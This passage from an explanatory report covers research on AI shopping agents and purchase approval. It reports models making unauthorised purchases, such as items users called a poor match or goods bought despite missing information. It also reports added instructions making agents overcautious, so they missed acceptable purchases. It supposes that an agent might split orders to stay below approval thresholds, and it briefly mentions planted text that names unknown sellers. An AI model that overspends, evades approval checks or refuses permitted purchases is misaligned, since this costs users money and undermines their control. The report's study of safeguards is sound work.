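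The researchers gave the same kinds of case to 16 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an item was priced 20% above an explicit limit, the models bought it in only 0.4% of cases. But they bought 89% of the items they had been told were a poor match for the user's taste. In 60% of their purchases with inadequate product information, the model had marked the information as missing or contradictory.

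Non-refundable hotel rooms are the closest comparison to the $200 flight. The models held back in 81% of cases when told to buy only if certain, but in only 10% when told to "just buy the best match". The users had not required a refundable room, so the models weren't breaking a stated rule by buying. This is a good reason to state the refund condition for the flight rather than rely on the agent's caution.

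Shimizu and colleagues tried three ways to improve the line:

- **Learning from the user's answers.** A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in about 79% of new cases.
- **Giving the agent a written summary of the user's preferences.** This reduced unauthorised purchases for all 16 models, from 42% to 11% of the relevant cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 87% to 48% for the worst model.
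- **Adding a separate check.** A second, cheaper model judged whether the product information answered the user's concern. If it did not, the agent had to ask. This stopped every purchase in the cases designed to have inadequate information.

The 79% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because people withheld automatic purchase in 75% of fashion cases, so a program that always asked would also be right most of the time there. Learning seems more useful for hotels, where the learned rule matched 81% of answers and always asking would match only about half. What the models learned in one domain also didn't carry over to the other. For the one participant who judged all 270 cases, a model trained on fashion or hotels predicted only about 32% of the three-way answers in the other domain.

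The agents followed the written summary more often than not, but unreliably, as is usual with instructions. It also made them too cautious, raising the share of acceptable automatic purchases they failed to make from 15% to 36%. In the most permissive condition, the separate check needed 181 prompts, compared with 657 for always asking. But the researchers tested it on short, neatly labelled descriptions, not on live shops.

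### Business purchasing

Companies have an advantage over consumers because many already have budgets, approved suppliers and rules about who must sign for what. The finance department can put these limits into a virtual card or purchasing system and let the agent act freely within them, so employees don't have to invent a policy for it. Many companies also compare an invoice with the order and the delivery record before paying, which would catch the repeat charges that some models missed in Agent Money Benchmark.

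Software services are a likely early use of agent payments. Under a partnership announced in June, OpenAI's agents choose and make purchases while Visa manages authorisation and monitors for fraud, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that could in future buy extra computing or access to another company's software within limits set by the user. Little public data exists on how much companies let agents buy today.

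Existing controls won't always suit agents. Few employees would split an order to stay below an approval threshold, but an agent might do so because each small order goes through. The result would be the same as in Kurady and colleagues' office-supplies example. An approved-supplier list helps against planted text that names an unknown seller, but not against an approved supplier that overcharges.

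### Is a final click worth the attention?

Having a person check the purchase of a $190 ticket is usually worth the time. When Yan's participants approved every action, each decision took eight seconds on average. At that rate, checking 100 purchases takes about 13 minutes. Reading the fare rules takes longer, but a mistake on a non-refundable ticket could cost the whole fare. Checking the median x402 payment of about half a cent isn't worth it, because eight seconds of a person's time at $20 an hour is worth about four cents, or eight times the purchase.

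The click may also protect less as it becomes routine, because of the consent fatigue that NIST describes. Yan's session was too short to test this, since it covered 18 decisions in one sitting rather than several a day for a year.

Mastercard expects people to give agents more authority as the agents repeatedly make purchases successfully, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026). Trust will probably develop this way, but a few successful purchases are weak evidence of a low error rate, and success at buying groceries is little evidence that an agent can read fare rules.

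A sensible compromise, close to what South recommends for delegated access, is to enforce a spending cap on everything and ask the user to approve only purchases that are expensive, unusual or hard to reverse. For the flight, the approval screen should show the refund terms as prominently as the price, because the user usually has to check the refund condition, while the system can enforce the $200 limit on its own.
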